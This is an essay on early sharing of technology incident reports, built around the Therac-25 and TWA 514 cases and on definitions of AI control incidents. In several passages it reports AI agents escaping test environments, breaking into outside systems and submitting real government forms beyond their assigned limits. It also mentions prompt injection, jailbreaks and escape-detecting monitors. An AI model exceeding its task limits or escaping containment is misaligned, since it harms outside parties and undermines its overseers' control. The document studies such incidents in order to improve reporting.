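# Early Sharing of Incident Reports About Emerging Technologies Through Neutral Platforms and Trusted Environments

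## Who learns first when a new technology fails

Incident reporting means recording events in which a technology caused harm, or nearly did, and passing the record to people who can act on it. Aviation, nuclear power and medicine have organised schemes for this. Newer technologies often lack them, so the company that built the product tends to learn of a failure first and to decide alone whom to tell. Early sharing means passing on such reports before anyone has established the cause. Proposals for it usually rely on a neutral platform, an organisation that collects reports without punishing or competing with the senders, or on a trusted environment, a confidential setting where developers and regulators can discuss early safety findings without committing themselves. The history of the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine of the 1980s, illustrates the harm that can result when neither exists.

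### The Therac-25, 1985 to 1987

Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), a state-owned company, built the Therac-25 to treat tumours with electrons or, for deeper tissue, X-rays. Hospitals installed eleven, five in the United States and six in Canada. The X-ray mode needed a beam current about 100 times stronger than the electron mode, so a patient's safety depended on a rotating turntable that moved the right equipment into the beam's path. The previous model had independent circuits and mechanical interlocks to guard against a mismatch, but AECL left much of that work to software on the Therac-25. Between June 1985 and January 1987, the machine gave massive overdoses to six patients. No authority officially investigated the accidents, as Leveson notes in *Medical Devices*. The fullest account is *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*, which two computer scientists, Leveson and Turner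 (1993), pieced together from lawsuits, letters and regulators' files.

The first overdose happened on 3 June 1985 at a cancer centre in Marietta, Georgia. A woman felt intense heat during treatment and told the technician, "You burned me." The technician replied that this was not possible. Tim Still, the hospital's physicist, later estimated that she had received one or two doses of 15,000 to 20,000 rads, a unit of absorbed radiation. A normal single dose is about 200. He rang AECL to ask whether the machine could deliver its electron beam without spreading it, and three days later the company's engineers told him that it could not. When he raised the matter with colleagues and a professional organisation, AECL rang to warn him that such talk was libel unless he had proof. The account of this warning comes from Still's own recollection, in an interview for *Fatal Dose* (Rose, 1994).

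Seven weeks later, in Hamilton, Ontario, the machine stopped several times while its display read "no dose", and each time the operator pressed the key to proceed. An AECL technician later estimated the dose at 13,000 to 17,000 rads. This time the company sent an engineer and told users and regulators in both countries that there was a problem, but in its letter of 1 August to four American users it did not mention that anyone had been hurt. AECL could not reproduce the fault but suspected a faulty switch. It modified the machines and told hospitals that the hazard rate had improved by "at least five orders of magnitude". It told the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), but not the hospitals, that it could not be firm about the cause and could "only suspect".

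The consequences showed at the next hospital, in Yakima, Washington, where a patient developed a striped burn on her hip in December 1985. The staff wrote to AECL, which replied in February 1986 that no malfunction or operator error could have caused the damage. Leveson and Turner quote the letter as saying that "no other instances of similar damage" had apparently occurred, to her or anyone else. Rose suggests that "similar" may have referred to the stripes, but the hospital took the letter to mean that it had the only injured patient. Also reassured by the five orders of magnitude, the staff looked for another cause. They X-rayed the patient's heating pad to see whether its wires matched the stripes, found that they did not, and recorded the cause as unknown.

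In March 1986 a man in Tyler, Texas, received an overdose in less than a second, which later simulations put at 16,500 to 25,000 rads. The hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, says he asked AECL's people whether they knew of any other overexposures, and they said they did not. Leveson and Turner call this "odd", because AECL had already investigated the Hamilton accident and heard from Yakima. An anonymous source at the hospital told Rose they remembered a similar assurance. AECL suggested an electrical fault, but an independent engineering firm found none, and the hospital resumed treatment on 7 April. Four days later the machine overdosed a second patient, who died within three weeks; the first patient died that summer.

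Hager and the machine's operator then found the fault themselves. She remembered exactly what she had typed, and after repeating it many times they worked out that the software missed a change from X-ray to electron if the operator finished editing within about eight seconds. AECL's engineer could not reproduce the error until Hager explained how fast he had to type.

By then users had begun to share information with one another. Physicists in Ontario had heard about the Hamilton injury by word of mouth. After Yakima, Rose reports, physicists at various hospitals were exchanging phone calls and memos, though without much help from AECL. Users first met formally in August 1986, fourteen months after Marietta. All the users present complained about the lack of information. AECL's representative answered that the company did not wish to spread rumours and had no policy to "keep things quiet".

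The informal talk led to one discovery that AECL had not made. The Therac-20, the older model, shared some of its software with the Therac-25, and a physicist at a University of Chicago centre wondered whether his Therac-20 had the same fault. Its fuses had been blowing for years whenever a new class of students arrived, but nobody had been in a position to connect this with the lethal defect in Therac-25s elsewhere. Leveson and Turner recount that he traced the blown fuses to the same bug, which the students triggered by editing the screen in odd ways, and that the Therac-20's hardware circuits shut off the beam each time. He told the FDA, which told the other owners.

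The sixth overdose, at Yakima in January 1987, came from a different bug. A counter in the software rolled over to zero on every 256th pass, and on that pass the program skipped its check of the turntable. An AECL manager said that changes the company had planned after Tyler but not yet installed would have prevented the overdose. AECL, the users and the regulators of both countries did not review all six accidents together until March 1987. According to a Canadian regulator who attended, they agreed on a course of action in one day. The physicists insisted on a hardware device that would cut the beam after a single excessive pulse. Once Yakima had it, the physicist there and an AECL representative put the old software back, disconnected the other safety mechanisms one by one, and could not defeat the device.

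In a statement to Rose, AECL said that Leveson and Turner's article was inaccurate in places and gave the company too little credit for its fast response, but its spokesman declined to name the errors. Leveson had also been an expert witness in two of the lawsuits. Still, the points that matter most here rest on dated letters. It is harder to know whether earlier sharing would have saved the patients at Tyler, because nobody had yet found the software fault and switching the machines off meant refusing treatment to people with cancer. The record supports a narrower claim, that Yakima and Tyler both ruled out the machine as the cause partly because AECL had told them that nobody else had been hurt.

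### What each party could see

In principle, the developer has the most information about failures. AECL received the telephone calls, service records, hospitals' letters and legal papers from every site, and it alone held the source code, which it refused to show to users. In practice, this knowledge was scattered across the company. Its quality assurance manager told the FDA that nobody had reported the Marietta accident to AECL before March 1986, "although some rather odd questions" had come from Still. Yet the patient had sued in the autumn of 1985, and some administrators must have known. Leveson and Turner see this as the result of having no procedure for following up reports. That is different from concealment, but a hospital asking about other cases gets the same useless answer. AECL had also found faults involving the cursor key at Marietta and one other clinic during 1985, and thought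 it had fixed them. Nobody can now establish whether those faults were related to the deaths at Tyler.

A user, here the hospital, sees one machine in great detail. Hager's operator could supply the sequence of keystrokes that AECL's engineers lacked, but no hospital could tell from its own records whether its case was the first or the fourth. The people harmed are often the first to learn that something has happened, though they know the least about the cause. Patients can at least complain to a doctor, but an affected outsider, who neither built the technology nor chose to use it, may not even know which product did the damage.

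Regulators depend on others to report failures. American rules at the time required manufacturers and importers to report deaths, serious injuries and dangerous malfunctions, but Congress did not extend the duty to hospitals until 1990. As far as Leveson and Turner could determine, the FDA did not learn of the Marietta accident until after the Tyler accidents, and it first learned of those from the Texas health department. They also cite a study by Congress's auditors which found that the FDA knew of less than 1 percent of the deaths, serious injuries and equipment malfunctions in hospitals.

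A rival developer normally learns nothing about a failure, even when it has the most to gain from knowing. AECL had built its earlier machines with a French company, CGR, and after the partnership ended each firm could keep using the shared technology in its own products. A bug inherited from the shared code could therefore have been in CGR's machines too.

### Why novelty makes it worse

Some of this applies to any product, but a new technology starts with few units in use. With eleven machines in two countries, most hospitals would never see a second case. The director of radiation oncology at Marietta said the staff there were confused because they had never before seen an overtreatment of that size.

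New technologies also lack agreed names for their failures. At Tyler the screen showed "Malfunction 54", a message that, according to Leveson, AECL had expected to use only during its own development. Operators saw such codes so often that they stopped paying attention; one clinic had about 40 low-dose malfunctions on some days. When people did investigate, they attributed the injuries to causes they already knew, such as a bad switch, an electric shock or a heating pad. AECL's 1983 safety analysis had apparently left out software errors, so an engineer working from it had no category for the true cause.

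The regulator may be new to the problem as well. The FDA was an established agency, but it had little experience of faults in computerised devices, and it had let the Therac-25 onto the market under a procedure for products substantially equivalent to existing ones. A generation later, between the end of 1999 and February 2010, the agency received 1,182 reports about radiotherapy devices, according to an FDA analysis. Of these, 74 percent concerned linear accelerators, the type of machine to which the Therac-25 belonged, and software problems were among the most frequently reported. By then, hospitals had an established way to report an unusual burn and a category to file it under.

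Incident reports are only as useful as the analysis done on them. *The Therac-25* (Leveson, 2017), which looks back at the machine's overdose accidents after thirty years, observes that accidents of this type have continued, that investigators still tend to blame operators, and that the FDA puts more effort into the reporting of such events than into preventing them.

### Where a report can go

The least public route is an internal log that a developer keeps for its own engineers. A notice goes to the users or victims who need to protect themselves, as AECL's letters to hospitals should have done. A report to a regulator reaches someone with the power to order a recall. Confidential schemes, such as NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, accept reports while protecting the people who send them. An industry group pools reports among organisations that share a technology, as the Therac-25's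 owners eventually did for themselves. A public database lets anyone search the reports, including competitors, journalists and lawyers.

Companies often investigate artificial intelligence (AI) security incidents internally and keep the lessons to themselves, according to the Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026). The paper presents a draft plan for a confidential exchange, written by contributors from Cisco, NVIDIA and other firms.

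The matter is urgent because some AI products now act by themselves. An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools, such as a web browser or the ability to run code, to pursue a goal that someone has set. Developers and outside assessors run evaluations, in which they give an agent tasks and record what it can do and how it behaves. Since a task may involve something dangerous, such as breaking into a computer, testers often run it in a sealed test environment, a set of machines cut off from outside networks so that nothing the agent does should affect anything elsewhere.

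GovAI's September 2026 policy brief, *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, describes how AI agents got out of test environments that year and entered outside companies' systems without authorisation. Outsiders often learned of such events late, through independent research or disclosures by AI firms, breached companies and government evaluators. A breached company is in roughly the same position as the patient at Marietta, able to see the injury but with little means of finding out what caused it.

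This raises three questions. The first is why anyone should share a report early, when the cause is unknown and the report may be wrong. AECL's worry about rumours had some basis, since its own theory of the faulty switch was probably wrong and Yakima relied on it. The second is why developers hold back. Leveson and Turner mention fear of liability and of lost business, and some of the physicists at the March 1987 meeting brought lawyers. The third and hardest is what arrangement could have got Still's question from Marietta to Yakima and Tyler within weeks, without relying on AECL's goodwill or on which physicists happened to know one another.

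## Incidents, near misses and irregularities

The bug that killed patients on the Therac-25 only blew fuses on the older Therac-20. Safety specialists use different terms for the deaths, the blown fuses and the bug, and the term that applies often determines whether anyone has to file a report.

### The basic terms

An accident is an event that causes unintended harm, such as the overdoses at Tyler. An incident is a broader category that covers any event in which the technology caused harm or crossed a limit that someone had set for it. A near miss is an event that could foreseeably have become an incident but did not, because a safeguard worked or people were lucky.

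Engineers usually use "hazard" to mean a standing source of possible harm, such as the strong beam current of the Therac-25's X-ray mode. A flaw is a defect in the product, whether or not anything ever triggers it. Security engineers call a flaw a vulnerability if an attacker could exploit it.

An irregularity is an unexpected result or behaviour whose significance nobody yet knows. The Therac-20's blown fuses were irregularities until a physicist traced them to the bug and recognised them as near misses. Because the classification depends on what people know about an event, any scheme that sorts reports by type will misclassify some early reports.

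### Aviation and the OECD

Civil aviation has the most settled vocabulary. Annex 13 to the Convention on International Civil Aviation defines an accident as an event, between the time people board for a flight and the time they have all left, in which someone dies or is seriously injured, the aircraft sustains major damage, or the aircraft goes missing. An incident is any other event in the operation of an aircraft that affects or could affect safety. A serious incident is one that carried a high probability of an accident, and a note in the annex says it differs from an accident only in its result.

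"Could affect" covers almost anything, so aviation authorities add narrower tests. The US Federal Aviation Administration recognises a near mid-air collision if two aircraft risk colliding because they have come within 500 feet of each other, or if a crew member reports that a collision hazard existed, even if the distance was not measured.

In 2024 the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries that develops common policy standards, published definitions of AI incidents and hazards. It defines an AI incident as an event, circumstance or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads, directly or indirectly, to harm. The harm may be to people's health, to the running of critical infrastructure, to human and other legally protected rights, or to property, communities or the environment. The definition of an AI hazard is the same, except that the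 event or circumstance "could plausibly lead" to an incident. Because the definition covers circumstances as well as events, a known flaw can be a hazard even if it has never had any effect.

The same event can therefore have different names. Suppose an AI system suggests the wrong dose for a patient and a nurse notices in time. This is an incident by analogy with aviation, but a hazard under the OECD's definitions. Counting such events across two databases that use different terms requires matching the terms first.

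### Accidents and attacks

The OECD also has a common reporting framework, a shared set of fields for describing AI incidents. Two standards bodies, ETSI and ISO, are considering it as a basis for their own work. *When it comes to AI incidents*, an essay on the OECD's AI website that does not necessarily reflect the organisation's views, argues that the framework works well for safety incidents but poorly for security incidents, meaning those an attacker caused on purpose. In one safety incident, a British traffic camera misread the text on a pedestrian's shirt as a number plate, and officials fined an unrelated person. In one security incident, someone apparently entered fraudulent prompts through a dashboard and got an AI trading agent to transfer 55.5 ether, a digital currency, out of a wallet.

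If a facial recognition system fails to recognise people with certain features as human, investigators need to know who is harmed and how. If burglars alter their faces so that a home security camera does not detect them, investigators also need to know how easy the trick is, how many people know it, and which other products contain the same component. According to the essay, the OECD framework does not cover these additional questions.

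The two kinds of report also need different handling. A warning about a misreading camera can be shared widely with little harm, but a description of a vulnerability may help attackers. Security specialists therefore tend to keep a vulnerability secret until someone has fixed it, unless attackers already know about it. The essay proposes either extra fields for security incidents or a separate process for them, with a way to transfer reports between the two processes, because the person who reports an event may not know whether an attacker was involved.

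US agencies are moving towards a similar split. In May 2026 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes technical standards for the US government, held a workshop with more than 400 participants. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a bulletin about the resulting report, distinguishes attacks on AI systems from harms that arise through misuse, malfunction or unintended actions. NIST may divide its main incident-response guidance in the same way, with Part A covering cybersecurity and Part B the rest, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*. Misuse is hard to place in this division, because a person who misuses a system may intend harm without attacking the system, and the OECD essay would treat at least some such cases, such as fraud by face-swapping, as security incidents.

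### The US definition of a control incident

The most detailed definitions for AI agents come from *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*, a set of ten voluntary practices that NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) issued on 16 October 2026. It is mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little human supervision. The agencies use the term "super intelligence" for AI because a recent executive order requires it (ExecutiveGov, *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*).

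In their definition, a control incident occurs when one or more agents take "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise policies, controls or security measures the operator imposed to define the scope of the task or ensure human oversight. These measures may be explicit or implicit, so an agent can cause a control incident without breaking a written rule if a reasonable reading of the task would have ruled the action out.

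"Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor any adversarial source directed the agent to take the action. The agencies treat actions that result from prompt injection or a backdoored model, for example, as instructed, and so not as the primary cause of a control incident. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads, such as a web page, and the agent follows them. A backdoored model has a hidden behaviour that someone built in deliberately.

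They also contrast the new term "control incident" with the existing US definition of a cybersecurity incident, in which a computer system or its information is the target. In a control incident, the AI system is the source. One event can be both, for example if an agent breaks into another company's computers without being told to. But a control incident need not involve hacking. An agent might move a physical device without authorisation, contact outsiders, make an unauthorised payment, or exploit a weakness that a person left open by mistake.

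Finally, a control incident doesn't have to affect anyone outside the organisation. The document summarised in the NSA's (2026) press release includes the case of an agent that broke its limits inside a test environment and affected nothing else. A developer who relied on the press release might leave that case out, because it describes control incidents as significant actions "with real-world impacts" outside the user's intent.

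A control near-miss is an occurrence that did not result in a control incident but "presented a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of doing so". This is narrower than the OECD's definition of a hazard because something must have happened, so a software flaw alone does not qualify. The case of the nurse who caught the wrong dose probably falls outside both US terms, because a bad answer to a question the system was supposed to answer breaks no limit.

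In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an executive of the security company Mitiga calls the exclusion of attacks a blind spot, and objects that the practices address the organisations that run the agents but not the ones the agents break into. The first complaint seems overstated, since a successful prompt injection would usually meet the older definition of a cybersecurity incident. A more practical difficulty is that the classification depends on the cause. When an agent first behaves strangely, its operator may not know whether a hidden instruction was involved, and an early report may be due before the operator can find out.

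### Whom the agencies want informed

The last three of the ten practices, which the lawyer Frances Green summarises in the National Law Review, concern reporting. Organisations should notify everyone whose systems an agent compromised or exploited, including those it only passed through to reach something else. They should give the people responding at those organisations a timeline and transcripts of what the agent did, and share lessons with the other companies involved, such as the firms that supplied the model, the evaluation or the computing infrastructure.

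When reporting to government, organisations should first meet their legal obligations, which may include reports to CISA and law enforcement. After that, the agencies ask them to voluntarily report control incidents and near-misses to specialised centres at NIST and the NSA. These reports should focus on what the agent did without permission and why, not only on which systems it compromised. A conventional breach report would often omit the unauthorised actions and the reasons for them, although these are what another developer with a similar model would most want to know.

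The practice on informing the public leaves the most discretion. The Vanguard USA describes it as sharing details where appropriate and "as early as feasible", while according to Green's summary, organisations share them when and where the rules require it. Elsewhere in the document, the agencies recommend a channel through which affected outsiders can send reports.

Although the practices are voluntary, Green expects the definitions to appear in contracts, insurance questionnaires and litigation. If she is right, the wording will matter even to companies that never report to the government.

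### Testing the definitions

On 9 October 2026, a week before the agencies published, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, described a case that is a good test of the new terms. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists four categories of behaviour, including submitting a sensitive form on a real website when the model should not have. According to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, an unreleased research model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a government form, but the copy failed to load or the model closed it by accident, and the model submitted the real form.

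A State Department spokesman said that Anthropic's agents had submitted 20 visa applications through a public form, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Reveals Claude AI Model Went Rogue, Submitted Fake Tip To Police*. All were incomplete, so the department did not process them. PJ Media's *AI Filed 20 Visa Applications. Trump’s White House Wants Answers* (2026) points out that Anthropic never said which agency received the form in its example. It is reasonable to infer that Anthropic and the department are describing the same events, but this has not been confirmed.

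On these facts, nobody instructed the model to use the live site and no attacker was involved. The operator had at least implicitly confined the task to a practice form. Hoefer (2026) concludes in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* that the case looks a lot like a control incident. That seems right, but it depends on what "significant" means. The agencies do not define the word, and they list severity scores among the areas for future work. Anthropic says the cases had minimal real-world impact and considers them much less severe than the security breaches it disclosed in the summer. However, a model in a test repeatedly entered a live government procedure. The OECD would class the case as a hazard at most, unless someone could show that the applications did harm.

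In another of Anthropic's cases, the company asked a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, to stop before the final submission of a form. The model submitted it several times because it expected one more confirmation page. The US definition has no test of intent, so it can cover a misunderstanding like this as well as a deliberate workaround.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a filter that detects attempts to escape a test environment or probe it aggressively, blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. If the filter stops an agent one step before it leaves the environment, and nothing else happened, no control failed and the event is a near miss. But the agent may already have broken a limit in earlier steps. Anthropic also reports that models used various misconfigurations in their test environments without compromising anything outside.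 Some of these events could be full control incidents, since the US definition requires no outside victim and the agencies include misconfigurations among their examples. A developer might well record all of them as successes because nothing got out.

In a jailbreak, a user words a request so that the model does something its developer trained it to refuse. This is not a control incident, however bad the result, because the user counts as an adversarial source and the action counts as instructed. If the output leads to an injury, the OECD would call it an AI incident. Even if it causes no harm, the developer still has a vulnerability to fix. Hoefer notes that the White House's new Super Intelligence Force is also looking at jailbreaks. The definition of a control incident is less clear about a well-meaning user whose request takes an agent past the operator's limits, since that user is neither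 the operator nor an adversary.

### Where to set the threshold

Every reporting scheme needs a threshold, a level of harm or risk above which people should report. The visa case shows that a high threshold can miss incidents worth disclosing. According to an Anthropic statement that PJ Media reproduces, the company extended its search to a much wider range of tests and looked first for incidents as severe as the summer's breaches. It found none. When it then searched for less severe incidents, it found cases in which models had interacted with real websites in ways the company did not intend.

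Low thresholds create a lot of review work, however. Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four incidents in which its models had reached the open internet, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. If a monitor wrongly flagged one harmless transcript in a million, that search would produce about 480 false alarms, or 120 for every real incident. Software can sort through many of them, but a person has to read the rest. The Therac-25's operators had this problem on a small scale and came to ignore its error codes.

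Apollo Research (2025), a group that studies dangerous behaviour in AI models, argues that a definition can also be too complicated. In cybersecurity, it says, a company with too narrow a definition misses attacks, and one with too wide a definition creates needless work. If the definition is too complicated, staff take longer to decide whether an event qualifies, which gives the attacker more time. The US definition is demanding to apply because someone has to judge whether an action was significant, whether anyone instructed it and whether it broke an implicit limit, and the evidence may be in a long transcript.

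A vague threshold also makes counts hard to compare. The Mitiga executive writes in TechRadar that four AI companies disclosed roughly 30 cases of unauthorised agent actions between July and October 2026, but that his own tally of lab reports and documented instances is probably over 80. Part of the gap may come from how cases are counted, since the visa applications could be one incident or 20. He also estimates that about half of the cases reached an outside party. If so, a scheme that required an outside victim would have excluded the other half.

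The choice of threshold matters somewhat less if reports below it go to a less demanding channel. The agencies recommend that organisations set severity scores in advance for both incidents and near-misses, which would let a reader deal with the worst first and keep the minor ones for comparison. Hoefer expects a large body of such reports to show which alarming behaviours in tests rarely lead to harm. That would help in setting the threshold, but someone must first collect minor reports for a while to learn which ones can be dropped.

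### Why irregularities go unreported

Near misses are easier to recognise than irregularities, because someone can describe the accident that did not happen. Suppose a laboratory tests ten batches of a new material on living cells, and the cells exposed to one batch die at three times the usual rate. Nobody has come into contact with the material outside the laboratory, so there has been no accident. The sample may have been contaminated, the instrument may have been badly calibrated, or the material may have interfered with the test. A small change in manufacturing may also have made the material toxic.

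None of the definitions above fits this case well. Even if the US agencies' wording applied to materials, one odd reading would hardly establish a "reasonably foreseeable" risk. The OECD's "could plausibly lead" is broader, but the laboratory does not yet know whether harm is plausible. Aviation's "could affect" would probably cover the reading, along with nearly every other result the laboratory had trouble explaining.

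*AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) offers an alternative definition that does not depend on harm. Before releasing an advanced AI system, its developer would write a "national security case", a set of claims about the system's safety with reasons for believing them. An incident would be "any event which weakens a claim" made in this document. If the maker of the new material had written a similar document, the odd reading would count as an incident immediately, even if nobody knew the cause, because it weakens the claim that the material is harmless.

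This definition is an improvement for surprises that bear on something the developer thought to claim, but it helps less with others. AECL's 1983 safety analysis apparently left out software errors, so strange behaviour by the software might not have weakened any claim in it. The definition also has no lower limit. Almost any unexpected result weakens some claim slightly, so it still needs a threshold for how much weakening is enough.

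Expecting a formal report at this stage may be a mistake. Slides from the May 2026 workshop, NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), describe incident reporting as a formal notification to a designated authority about a qualifying event, and information sharing as a continuing exchange among developers, researchers, governments and civil society for learning and prevention. An irregularity is not yet a qualifying event, so it fits the exchange better. But under a formal duty, people at least know when to act and whom to contact, whereas in an exchange someone has to decide that an unexplained result is worth a colleague's time.

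A laboratory that gets an unusual reading from a material has sensible reasons to decide that it is not an incident. An ordinary explanation, such as a dirty sample, is often correct, and a scientist who raises a false alarm loses some credibility for next time. The laboratory will probably repeat the test and, if the second result is normal, blame the sample and move on. Another laboratory that gets the same reading from a similar material is likely to do the same, and neither will know about the other's result.

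## The argument for pooling reports from many developers

If the two laboratories had compared their readings, each would have had a reason to doubt that a dirty sample was to blame. Pooling means that several developers send their reports to one place, where someone compares them. The argument that this prevents harm has four premises:

1. Serious failures have precursors, meaning earlier and milder events with the same underlying cause.
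2. One developer sees too few precursors to recognise a pattern.
3. Other developers can use what one of them has learned.
4. The people who receive a warning act on it in time.

A pooled report can prevent an incident only if all four conditions hold. Even if each held independently in 70% of cases, all four would hold in only about a quarter of all cases.

### Whether disasters have precursors

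*Early Warning*, a paper on confidential reporting, makes the usual argument that accidents hardly ever happen without warning, because the individual failures behind an accident are rarely unique, even if their combination is.

The idea goes back at least to Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an American insurance company and published *Industrial Accident Prevention* in 1931. He estimated that for every accident that caused a major injury, 29 caused minor injuries and 300 caused none. In 1969 Frank Bird, who also worked in insurance, analysed about 1.75 million accidents at 297 companies and calculated a ratio of one serious injury to 10 minor injuries, 30 cases of property damage and 600 near misses. Safety managers usually draw these ratios as a triangle with the serious injuries at the top, and many concluded that a company could reduce serious injuries by reducing the less harmful incidents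 at the base.

That conclusion follows only if the events at the base have the same causes as the ones at the top. Heinrich's figures are weak evidence for it. Fred Manuele, a safety engineer, looked for the original records and could not find them. He also showed that Heinrich had changed his description of the ratio between editions without explaining why. The ratio must also depend on the hazard, since a fall from a roof is much more likely to cause serious injury than a paper cut is.

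The oil company BP made a version of this mistake. In March 2005 an explosion at its refinery in Texas City killed 15 people. A panel chaired by the former secretary of state James Baker investigated safety at BP's American refineries and reported in 2007 that the company had taken falling rates of personal injury as a sign that its industrial processes were safe. Slips and cut hands have little to do with whether a distillation tower overflows, so a fall in injuries is almost no evidence that an overflow has become less likely.

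There is better evidence for the narrower claim that near misses and more serious events have similar causes. Linda Wright and Tjerk van der Schaaf (2004) compared the causes of near misses, of events that damaged property and of events that injured or killed people on British railways. Only three of the 21 types of cause occurred in significantly different proportions across the three groups. Failing to find differences is weaker evidence than showing that the causes match, and railways are an old technology with well-understood faults. Wright and van der Schaaf also pointed out that the idea of common causes is separate from the numerical ratio, and that critics of the ratio often think they have refuted both.

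For pooling, it matters only whether minor incidents share causes with serious ones, not how many minor incidents occur for each serious one. The Therac-20's blown fuses were precursors of the deaths at Tyler because they shared a cause. By the same test, an AI agent probing the edge of its test environment may be a precursor of a break-in at another company, but a chatbot getting a date wrong probably is not.

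Another difficulty is that most of the evidence comes from investigators working backwards from an accident. They nearly always find earlier events that look like warnings, partly because they know what to look for. Someone judging those events beforehand sees many similar ones that are not followed by an accident. So the premise is plausible for many accidents, but this does not mean that a typical precursor predicts much on its own.

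### What one developer can see

The statistical argument for pooling is easier to check because it is mostly arithmetic. Suppose a fault appears on average once in 10,000 runs of a system, and five developers each make 3,000 runs. The chance that all 3,000 of a developer's runs avoid the fault is 0.9999 to the power of 3,000, or about 0.74, so each developer has about a 26 percent chance of seeing the fault even once.

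The chance of seeing it exactly once is 3,000 × 0.0001 × 0.9999 to the power of 2,999, or about 22 percent. The chance of seeing it twice or more is only about 4 percent. The second figure matters more in practice, because people tend to explain away a strange result they have seen only once.

If the developers pool everything, someone can look across 15,000 runs. The chance of at least one sighting rises to 78 percent, and of at least two to 44 percent. Pooling triples the chance of noticing the fault and multiplies the chance of seeing it recur by about twelve.

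| Arrangement | At least one sighting | At least two sightings |
|---|---|---|
| One developer alone | 26% | 4% |
| Five developers, every event reported | 78% | 44% |
| Five developers, half of events reported | 53% | 17% |
| Five developers, one event in five reported | 26% | 4% |
| Five developers, every event reported, but only two have the fault | 45% | 12% |

The benefit disappears quickly if people withhold events. If only one event in five reaches the pool, the chance of a sighting falls back to 26 percent, so the pool provides no more information than any one developer could get from its own runs.

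Some schemes do much better than that. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, cite an estimate that 91 percent of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft are reported to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). At that rate, the pool in the example would have a 74 percent chance of at least one sighting and a 40 percent chance of at least two. Most of the reports came through one central system, but at least ten other systems contributed. Air traffic staff supplied 7 percent of all reports and added details to another 7 percent that others had filed. However, developers with an embarrassing result to report are unlikely to match the 91 percent rate, because a bird strike often leaves visible damage and is seldom anyone's fault.

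The calculation assumes that all five developers have the same fault. If only two of them do, the other three contribute 9,000 runs in which it cannot appear. It is hard to know in advance how often competing products share a fault. The Therac-25's maker and its former French partner shared code, and AI companies sometimes share evaluation contractors, but a fault may also come from something specific to one company's training.

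It also assumes that the runs are independent, meaning that knowing the result of one doesn't help predict the result of another. If all five developers instead ran the same 3,000 tasks and always got the same results, the pool's chance of a sighting would stay at 26 percent, and any sighting would come from all five at once. Real cases fall between these extremes, because developers in one field tend to use similar tests.

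The argument depends on how many times each developer can expect to see the fault, which is 0.3 in this example. A company that reviews hundreds of millions of transcripts would see a one-in-10,000 fault tens of thousands of times and would need no help noticing it. The example fits rarer events better. Anthropic found four cases in its transcripts, a rate of about one in 120 million. A smaller developer with the same rate and a tenth of the transcripts would have about a one in three chance of finding any.

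Pooling reports does not guarantee that anyone will recognise two sightings as the same fault. If each developer also reports 30 unrelated oddities, the analyst must sort through 150 of them, and the two reports that match may use different names for the fault. A pool of AI reports also needs the right contributors. Wei and Heim observe that public AI incident databases often lack the information needed to learn from an event, and that most of the top contributors to one of the best known, the AI Incident Database, come from civil society. Such databases collect what outsiders notice, but the odd results in the example would mostly be in developers' own logs.

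### TWA Flight 514: a warning that stopped at one airline

On 1 December 1974, Trans World Airlines (TWA) Flight 514 flew into Mount Weather in Virginia, about 25 nautical miles from Dulles airport near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, gives the history in its *Aircraft Accident Report Trans World Airlines, 727-231, Berryville, Virginia* (1975).

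Crosswinds had stopped landings at Washington National, so the crew diverted to Dulles. A controller cleared them for the approach while they were still 44 miles from the airport. The captain thought this meant he could descend at once to 1,800 feet, the altitude he had seen on the side view of his chart. That altitude was safe only after a point called Round Hill, and the mountain was before that point. The controller expected the crew to follow the altitudes on the chart and gave them no minimum altitude.

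About six weeks earlier, a crew from another airline had made the same mistake on the same approach and landed safely. NASA ASRS, the confidential reporting scheme that grew out of the crash, identifies the airline as United. *Early Warning* says the crew discovered the mistake when they saw the mountain in good weather, while the NTSB says they worked it out from the chart after landing.

United had started an anonymous reporting programme for its crews that January, so the pilots told the company. Someone at United contacted FAA staff at the Dulles tower and came away believing that controllers would in future give the clearance about 30 miles out and watch the flights on radar when they had time. The company also showed the chart to several of its own pilots, who all read it correctly. United concluded that it did not need to recommend anything to the FAA and sent its own crews a notice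 warning them not to start descending without checking the other minimum altitudes.

The warning did not reach other airlines, according to *Cross-Industry Applications of a Confidential Reporting Model*. It is less clear whether it reached the FAA. AOPA, an association of aircraft owners and pilots, quotes NASA's Linda Connell as saying that United had told the FAA about the confusing language and that the FAA "didn't know what to do with the information". She may have meant the contact with the tower, or something the NTSB did not record.

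The FAA had heard about the general problem long before the crash. The US Air Force questioned its procedures in 1967. On 1 July 1970, TWA itself wrote that the disagreement over what pilots should do after such a clearance could be disastrous. The FAA sent controllers a cautionary notice that December but cancelled it the following June. It was still corresponding with the Air Force about the problem ten days after the crash. FAA witnesses told the NTSB's hearing that they had not known of any potential misunderstanding, but the board rejected this and listed the agency's failure to act in time as a contributing factor.

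Both TWA and the FAA had known for four years that the phrase was ambiguous, which makes the case harder for advocates of pooling to use than the usual account, in which nobody passed the warning on. TWA and the FAA did not know about the October incident, which tied the ambiguity to a particular approach and a particular mountain. A pool might have given them that report, or it might have filed the incident as a single crew's error, much as United did after its other pilots read the chart correctly.

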